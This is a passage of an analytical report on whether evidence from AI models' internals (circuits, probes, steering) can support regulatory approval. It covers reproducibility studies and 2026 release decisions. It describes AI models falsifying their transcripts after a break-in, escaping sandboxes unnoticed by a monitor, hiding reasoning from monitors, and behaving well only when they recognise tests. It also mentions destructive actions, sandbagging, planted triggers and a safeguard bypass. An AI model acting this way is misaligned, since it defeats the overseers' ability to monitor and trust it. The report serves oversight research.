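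Reese and colleagues found triggers much easier to detect when the examiner had both the modified model and the original, because the examiner could concentrate on what had changed. An agency that buys a product based on an open-weight model can download the original, but it still needs the modified weights from the vendor.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

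*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, cites this result as part of a broader case. They argue that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce them to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any summary would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

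In a 2023 circuit discovery study, DeepMind researchers spent months examining how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and found components that seemed to be responsible. Those components explained less of the model's performance when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

This is a strong argument against waiting for a complete explanation of a large model before approving it. It is weaker against narrower uses of interpretability, because an examiner can look for one planted trigger without explaining the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott still support looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to steer behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. Representation engineering also needs access to activations, so for a regulator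 the dispute is mostly about which method to use.

More recent results are mostly bad for sparse autoencoders. Seth and Sankarapu cite comparisons in which the autoencoders did worse than probes and one in which they did worse than random baselines. Other studies found that steering with their features was fragile and that automatically labelled features were poor at detecting deception.

TrojAI's evaluators trained autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a small question-answering model that misbehaved when its input contained the word "playfully". They then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as a year, in different texts. If a feature represented the trigger, "playfully" should have changed the active features more than a harmless word such as "talkative" did. The active features did change in several layers, but they also changed between harmless texts, so the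 evaluators couldn't conclude that any feature represented the trigger. They add that a better-designed search might still find one.

Comparing sparse autoencoders with probes is slightly unfair, though, because a probe needs labelled examples of the property, while a sparse autoencoder is supposed to help when nobody knows what the property is. A sparse autoencoder that loses to a probe at detecting harmful intent could still help discover a hidden objective. The auditing game is closer to that problem, and Seth and Sankarapu treat it and other Anthropic research as the main evidence that such audits are becoming practical.

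DeepMind's doubts extend beyond this one method. In December 2025, its interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those that involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). These would include the behaviours of many AI agents that governments may now want to buy.

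### Can internals replace written reasoning?

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers has been an easier way to look for hidden intentions than examining its internals. Models have often written down what they were planning, but the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach their answers, and it is now becoming weaker evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

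One reason is that models need to write out less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

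Monitoring a model's actions can't fully replace examining its internals. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

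OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become a less dependable guide as models improve. Models became better at solving problems without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text. Developers train models to predict text, so OpenAI can't easily prevent the change.

AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Activations are the obvious candidate, because a model computes them whether or not it writes anything down. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

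When METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, they relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. According to Henry, the agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions examining activations. Doing so might have helped investigators check whether the written reasoning was honest, but the techniques may not have been good enough for such long and complicated episodes.

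### Which claims can each kind of evidence settle?

| Claim before a regulator | Tests | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags women more often than men | Settle it, given enough cases | Not needed, though it may explain the cause |
| The model can carry out a certain dangerous task | Settle it if the model succeeds | Not needed |
| A credit network uses applicants' ethnic origin | Show whether outcomes differ | Can show whether changing an internal representation of origin changes the score |
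| A particular answer is deceptive | Help if the examiner can check the facts | A probe can flag it, if the deception resembles its training examples |
| The model has no planted trigger of a known type | Reveal little if the trigger is rare | Can lower the odds considerably, if the detector works on similar models |
| The developer has completely removed a trigger | Show that the known trigger no longer works | Can't rule out what remains |
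| The model has no hidden objective or trigger of any kind | Can't settle it | Can't settle it |

Seth and Sankarapu sort the first and last of these claims in much the same way. They call mechanistic evidence "needed" to show that a model has no hidden objective, but accept that the methods aren't yet mature enough to show this. Documentation could help with some of the harder claims. For instance, a reliable record of who supplied the training data and who handled the weights would make tampering less likely, even though it reveals nothing about the network itself.

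Claims about dangerous abilities can belong in two different rows, depending on the test result. If a model succeeds at the task, the test has shown that it has the ability. If the model fails, the developer may want to claim that it lacks the ability. That is an absence claim, and the test doesn't settle it because a model can underperform on purpose.

A vendor can usually make a claim that a model lacks something easier to check by narrowing it. No current method can verify the claim "This model contains no triggers," but another examiner could check the claim "Our detector found 90 of the 100 triggers that outside testers planted in copies of this model, and found none in the original." The narrower claim covers only triggers like the planted ones, and the regulator would still have to decide whether 90 was enough.

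## Would two examiners reach the same finding about a model's internals?

Two examiners looking for a circuit would probably not reach the same finding. Even if both were competent and studied the same behaviour in the same model with the same software, their reports could contradict each other. The evidence for this comes from small language models. Probes are easier to reproduce, but mainly when both examiners build them from similar examples.

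If a research paper is wrong, other researchers can repeat the work and publish a correction a year later. But an approval file has to support a decision on a particular date, and few people outside the company may ever get to examine the model. Vendors could also exploit findings that depend on the examiner's choices. If ten defensible analyses of a credit network gave ten different answers, the vendor could run them all and file the most favorable one. If the regulator refused the product because of one analysis, the vendor could appeal with another.

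### Thousands of analyses of one small model

Ajay Pravin Mahale measured the problem in *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model's task was to work out who receives something. Given "When Sara and Omar visited the office, Omar handed a form to", it should continue with "Sara".

Anyone who searches for the circuit behind this skill has to make choices, and Mahale varied seven of them:

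- what the search optimises for
- how it disables a component
- which altered text it uses for comparison
- how it scores a circuit
- what score is good enough
- how the prompts are worded
- which random sample of prompts it uses

Every option came from published software. One search objective crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, or specifications. Fewer than half of these, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the required score.

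Fixed rules then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might put in the AI Act's technical file. Each statement described where in the network most of the circuit lay and whether it involved few or many components. The table shows how many specifications led to each statement.

| Main location | Few components | Moderate number | Many components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 477 | 36 | 3,107 |
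| Middle layers | 269 | 283 | 90 |
| Late layers | 2,153 | 657 | 489 |

The two most common statements put the same skill at opposite ends of the network. The commonest accounts for 3,107 of the 7,561 results, a share of 0.411. Squaring a statement's share gives the chance that two randomly chosen specifications both lead to it, so the chance that they disagree is one minus the sum of all nine squares:

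1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + 0.065² + 0.063² + 0.037² + 0.036² + 0.012² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.73

The exact figure is 73.2 percent. The circuits differed even more. The median pair shared 4 percent of the connections that appeared in either circuit. Two circuits of 200 connections each would share about 15 at that rate, whereas two random sets of 200 from the model's 32,491 connections would share about one. The searches were therefore not picking connections at random, but they usually produced largely different circuits.

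### What drives the disagreement?

The method of scoring circuits affected disagreement most. When Mahale compared only specifications that used the same scoring method, disagreement fell to 59.4 percent. Fixing any other single choice left it above 70 percent, and the random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

A standards body that chose what to standardise by its effect on circuit size could easily choose the wrong thing. Fixing how the software disables components reduced disagreement between the statements by only three percentage points, even though that choice, in combination with the altered text, explains 79 percent of the variation in circuit size.

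Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the statement, leaving only early, middle or late layers, and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, disagreement fell to 27.1 percent. This more fairly measures whether two examiners would place the skill in the same part of the network, and they would still differ more than one time in four. With size held fixed, the original statements differed 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for randomly drawn circuits. This is further evidence that the searches find something real.

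A regulator could eliminate the disagreement by specifying all seven choices, since identical settings give identical circuits. But the examiners' agreement would then show only that they had followed the same instructions.

The 73 percent figure also treats every combination of settings as equally likely. Real examiners who learned from the same tutorials would probably make similar choices and agree more often. Mahale also chose the rules that turn circuits into statements, though disagreement stayed between 70 and 77 percent with other cut-offs for size. The biggest limitation is that the study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

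Other research suggests that the problem isn't limited to GPT-2. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with a billion parameters. They repeatedly resampled the same data and searched for the circuit each time. The circuits overlapped by 56 percent on average, and they were less stable in Llama than in GPT-2. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80 percent across at least 100 such samples.

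Better methods could remove some of this instability. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), a method for searching image classifiers found circuits that overlapped by 97 percent when researchers changed only the random seed. This consistency wouldn't help much if the examiners also chose different settings.

### A rule for filing evidence

*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a claim only if enough of the defensible analyses support it. The provider would list the options that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, publish the rules for turning circuits into claims, and report what share of the defensible analyses support the most common claim. The regulator would set the required share but wouldn't have to decide which analysis was right.

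Mahale considered required shares of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The most common statement about GPT-2 reached 0.411. The vaguest version, a statement for people affected by a decision, had only two possible answers and reached 0.729, which is also below all three.

If a claim just meets a required share of 0.80, two examiners who pick specifications at random would disagree about one time in three. Both would support the claim 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and they would agree on some other claim at most another 4 percent of the time. With a required share of 0.95, they would disagree at most about one time in ten, which seems a more reasonable standard for refusing or approving a product.

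The rule can also give a high score to agreement that is uninformative. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touched every component in the model, so they all led to the same statement. A provider that filed random circuits of that size would have scored a perfect 1.0. The regulator should therefore also compare each claim with the results from random circuits of the same size, and reject the claim if they support it equally well.

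The provider could also raise the share of defensible options that produce the same finding by omitting from its list any that produce a different one. An outside body would need to write the list, or at least be able to add to it.

### Can different circuits both be right?

Two examiners who report different circuits might still be describing the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models in the Pythia family. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and the researchers varied how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words generally worked for common words too, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared at most of the word-frequency levels recovered at least 99 percent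 of the circuits' performance.

A serious objection to Mahale's study is that it might have counted different descriptions of the same mechanism as disagreements. Mahale checked whether the GPT-2 circuits got the same examples right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, about what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

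That result is less decisive than it looks, because many of these circuits could barely do the task. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. An examiner could reasonably exclude them. The largest circuits agreed 92 percent of the time, although they still tended to make their few mistakes on different examples. It is harder to dismiss the idea that these circuits share a mechanism.

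The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the search method, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Both could be right if circuits are interchangeable within one method but not between methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select, which an examiner could do with fairly little computation on a small model.

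Some disagreement would remain even with unlimited data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

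The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. In a further experiment, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so a language model, which learns many tasks, may have fewer explanations than its size suggests, but nobody can count them in a model that large.

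Whether disagreement between examiners matters depends on the claim. Suppose several examiners disagree about how the housing assistant processes a foreign surname, but all find that changing its internal representation of the surname changes the decision. The regulator has then learned what it needs to know about discrimination. But which explanation is right matters much more if the provider wants to file an account of the system's general logic.

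### When published studies conflict

Peer review doesn't reliably settle these disputes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. Both teams studied tiny networks that take two rearrangements of a set of objects, such as "swap the first two" and then "reverse the order", and combine them into one. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that it sorts rearrangements into families and uses the families to narrow down the answer.

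*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams were partly right. Each had identified a real property of individual neurons, but neither had fully worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn them into programs that could guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without testing every input. A good explanation should make this possible. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to test every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

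Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by intervening on the network, which is usually considered the best check on mechanistic evidence. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where that explanation could not be true, the results also seemed to support it. An examiner could therefore run a sensible intervention, get the expected result and still report the wrong explanation.

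The newer explanation is also incomplete, since it provided no guarantee for about half of the networks. These networks have one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs. An examiner can measure their accuracy without an explanation by trying every input, but this is impossible for a commercial language model.

### What an auditor should ask for

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes guidelines that would help auditors judge findings about a model's internals. Its early suggestions are fairly basic, but many would be useful in an approval file.

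| Possible mistake | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The researchers show only favourable examples | Results on random or complete data, including failures |
| The method would "find" something in any network | The same analysis on a random model or with scrambled labels |
| The researchers mistake a correlation for a cause | An intervention on the relevant components |
| The result depends on one set of altered prompts | Results for several sets of prompts |
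| A feature's label fits only some cases | A check on how often the feature misses the concept |

The paper proposes that researchers develop these guidelines on a public platform, where they could post replications and failed experiments and trace each claim back to its evidence and assumptions. If an assumption proved false, the platform would warn people who followed the claims that depended on it. This might work well for research on open-weight models. A vendor would be unlikely to post findings about a confidential product, though its examiners could still use the guidelines. The paper also warns against trusting any such system before people have tested it in practice.

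Auditors also need to know which assumptions a finding depends on. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers who make causal claims to list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. They also ask researchers to test at least one assumption, or explain what evidence would count against it, and to describe how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

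In the surname example from the previous section, activation patching suggested that one activation could carry three-quarters of the surname's effect. That estimate assumes that the swap didn't switch on a normally inactive part of the network. The examiner could partly test this assumption by swapping in an activation from another application with a local surname, which should change very little.

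Lin and Liu examined ten papers on mechanistic interpretability and found that none had a section listing its assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the two people who assessed those papers saw only abstracts and basic details, where such a section wouldn't appear. The assessors also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). A regulator that required disclosure would have to define it carefully, or its own staff might disagree about who had complied.

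### Are probes easier to reproduce?

Defenders of mechanistic evidence can reply that a regulator could rely on probes instead of circuits. A probe classifies individual examples, so an examiner can test it on labelled examples that weren't used to build it. Two examiners can also compare how their probes classify the same examples.

Rerunning an existing probe on the same prompt almost always gives the same verdict. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three open-weight models, varying the precision of the arithmetic and the number of inputs processed together. Both can differ between a laboratory and a live service. When the probes were applied to the same prompt, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. When these variations led the model to generate different words, 12.9 percent changed, because the probes were then applied to different text.

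Two examiners would normally each train their own probes, which is a harder test. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes on seven models, using three random seeds for each. Accuracy ranged from 97.9 to 100 percent for one model but from 47.9 to 62.5 percent for another, so one examiner of the second model might have reported a weak signal and another none at all.

Directions in a model's activations seem more stable than circuits. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched for circuits in the same model using two samples of examples. The circuits' connections overlapped by 58 to 77 percent, but the steering directions built from them had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar result for probes. Researchers retrained a probe on 30 fine-tuned versions of a model,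 using the same data each time, and the new probes had a similarity of about 0.97 to the original.

That stability can disappear when examiners write their own examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes that are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Like the surname probe in the previous section, each contrasted two sets of examples, in this case prompts that announced a test and prompts that suggested ordinary use. Two probes built with the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9995, but the similarity between probes built with different wordings was only 0.37.

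The wording also changed the conclusions. Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings on four sizes of the same model. With 21 pairs, larger models appeared more aware of being tested, and with the other 15, they appeared less aware. Two published studies had disagreed about this, and both of their results fell within the range Noël got by changing the wording.

The claim that awareness rises with model size fails Mahale's filing rule, because only 21 of the 36 wordings (58 percent) support it. Two researchers who picked different wordings at random would disagree half the time. In another family of models, 83 percent of the wordings agreed, which would just pass at the lowest required share.

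Testing on held-out data doesn't necessarily reveal the problem. In the data used to score these probes, a program that only counted words could tell the two kinds of prompt apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly reports that probes for harmful requests had learned superficial patterns and did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Two examiners' probes could therefore agree on every held-out example because both relied on the same giveaway words.

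A regulator could make this less likely by having someone who has seen neither probe write the test examples and put the same giveaway words in both classes. The examiners should also vary the wording when they build their probes. Researchers usually use one wording, but Noël estimates that reliably comparing models would take about nine, even if the models differ as much as published results suggest.

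## Has evidence from inside a model influenced a real release or approval decision?

At least one developer, Anthropic, has used mechanistic evidence to help judge a model before release, but it doesn't say the evidence changed what it released. Outside evaluators' published findings are mostly about behaviour. The US government intervened in two companies' releases in 2026, and the evidence known to have played a part was also behavioural. Much of that record is secret, so mechanistic evidence could have played a part too.

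### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In tests that tempted it to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence, the model behaved very well, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. It may behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes an attempt to find out how much this recognition affected the model's behaviour.

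To find what had changed late in training, researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early snapshot of the model with the final version. On tests of misbehaviour, several of the ten features whose activity had grown most were related to fake or fictional content. For one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have affected the results.

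Another method used logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next word. It exaggerates whatever distinguishes a new model from an old one:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the only possible next words are "test" and "report". The old model scores them 2 and 3, and the new model scores both 3, so the new model picks each half the time. With α = 1, the amplified scores are 4 and 3, and the chance of "test" rises to 73 percent. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, the model called out tests more often, and often earlier. In one case, the amplified model identified a test that the unamplified model had not mentioned.

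In the most important experiment, researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent "this is a test", then steered the activations away from each one and reran 100 tempting scenarios. Ten of the directions were autoencoder features. The other four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as a real scenario from a fictional one.

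Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions and mentioned being tested more than 80 percent of the time. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less, and for some directions it also made the model misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Steering away from ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so strong steering alone doesn't explain the result. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same scenarios without steering.

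In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company and had been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan was coming, and the model could delete the files unnoticed during a maintenance window. It normally refused, in this case without mentioning a test. When researchers steered it away from the "testing" direction, it deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

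### How far to trust the result

Ordinary tests had given a score of 0 out of 100. The steering experiment gave a reason to doubt that score and a rough idea of how far off it might be.

With only 100 scenarios, a result of 9 percent is consistent with a true rate between about 4 and 16 percent, so it doesn't show that the steered model was better than Sonnet 4. It is also the highest result from 14 directions, and researchers had tuned the steering strength to produce large effects without making the text incoherent. Both choices would tend to exaggerate the problem.

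The directions might also represent something other than "this is a test". Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of them mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case steering away from them would suppress both. Noël found that probes for this kind of awareness depend heavily on the wording of their prompts, which adds to the doubt. Using 14 directions from two sources gave some protection against this.

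The effect was smaller in other scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40 percent. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that there was also a real improvement in the model.

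### Did it affect the release?

The system card explains the choice of safeguards more fully than any other decision. Anthropic chose its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons such as dangerous pathogens. The card bases this choice on capability tests, in which Sonnet 4.5 matched or outperformed models that already had those protections. Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer consider all the evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so they could have considered the steering results, but the card doesn't mention those results in explaining the choice.

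The steering results are part of the card's broader alignment assessment, which found that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet released, so they may have reassured the people who approved the release. Steering produced misbehaviour in 9 percent of scenarios. Anthropic might have delayed the model if the rate had been 60 percent, but we can't tell whether worse results would have stopped the release, because Anthropic didn't specify what rate would have been too high in its account of the experiment.

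The finding more clearly influenced Anthropic's views about testing. In the card, Anthropic calls for more realistic tests and recommends that white-box audits become a standard part of safety evaluation before release. The problem persists. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June 2026, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic says interpretability analyses indicate that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. "Aware" is a strong word for a pattern of activations, but if the finding is right, it gives the developer information that isn't in a log of the actions. Clearer instructions might be enough for a model that deletes a database because it has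 no representation of the rule against doing so, but a model that represents the rule and breaks it anyway needs different training.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. Its stated reason is the model's skill at cyberattacks, not this finding. It released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

Labels for internal features need similar care. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods for the earlier Mythos Preview, lists features called "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers estimated which features contributed to the model's actions, which is more informative than knowing which were active. But the guilt feature might also be active when the model reads a novel about guilt.

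In September 2026, with the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low. It did so because of the disclosure of real incidents, which is behavioural evidence. OpenAI or Google DeepMind may have used mechanistic evidence differently, but we can't determine that from Anthropic's documents.

### What outside evaluators have examined

The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that they, like Anthropic, found it much better than earlier models at recognising its situation, and that it seemed to use this awareness to behave well. Evaluators can see such awareness in a model's outputs when it says that it is being tested, but they would need to alter its activations to repeat the steering experiment.

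Other published results from outsiders also concern behaviour. METR tested how well Fable 5.1 could do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, includes another METR report on capabilities. The AI Security Institute's sandbox escape experiments used a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, which is more access than a customer gets, but they still measured the model's behaviour.

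The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. If "access" included the weights, evaluators may have examined some models' internals without publishing the results.

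The public may learn little about some evaluations, such as those for nuclear risk. Since February 2024, a US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect secrets, the agency gives even Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other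 trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

The order doesn't mention weights or activations, but it doesn't limit the government to querying a model either. It mainly concerns what a model can do, and evidence like the Sonnet 4.5 experiment could help an agency decide whether to believe a low score.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been on the market for three days. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

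Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same exploit.

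That comparison is strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, and it didn't require looking inside any model. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison because the other models were already available.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

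OpenAI faced a milder version of the same process. It showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released the model on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of the public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

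| Date in 2026 | Decision | Evidence named by Anthropic or the Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a bypass |
| June 26 | Approval for some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again | None specific to this decision |
| June 26 | Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's preview of its plans and the model's capabilities |
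| June 30 | End of the export controls | Comparison with other models, the new classifier and CAISI's tests of the safeguards |
| July 8 | Reported approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | None |

None of this evidence is mechanistic, and neither the text of the order nor the Congressional Research Service's analysis of it describes any mechanistic evidence. The analysis suggests that participating companies may face "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results, but those questions would mostly produce documentation and test reports.

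Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June 12 decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The voluntary framework could not have supplied either, because agencies had until August to write it. The government may have had classified reasons that neither Anthropic nor its critics knew about.

### Is it a licence?

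Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both articles present one person's argument. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Conner argues that other developers would hesitate to refuse a government request after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

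Developers can still formally decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that some might, which could leave gaps in coverage. But a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate. The GPT-5.6 release is consistent with Conner's argument, though two companies in one summer are limited evidence.

If the government does approve releases in practice, developers and the public would need to know what evidence it accepts. The administration finished its AI evaluation framework in the summer but hasn't published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

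On October 30, the government refused to release 30 more records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

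Seven pages probably can't hold a detailed method for examining a model, so any such method would have to be in another document, perhaps the classified benchmarking process. Researchers could run a probe or a steering experiment within the 30-day limit if they had the right access and tools ready. A detailed study of a circuit could take much longer. DeepMind spent months studying one task in Chinchilla.

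### When the developer examines itself

Anthropic's staff trained Sonnet 4.5, chose the directions to test, tuned the steering, interpreted the results and published them, while the company prepared to sell the model. Someone with a stake in the release could have influenced any of those steps without lying. For example, weaker steering would probably have produced less misbehaviour and a more reassuring report.

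The same conflict affects ordinary test results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's own testing frameworks and methods. Outsiders can at least run their own tests once a model is on sale, but they can't examine its activations unless the company gives them access.

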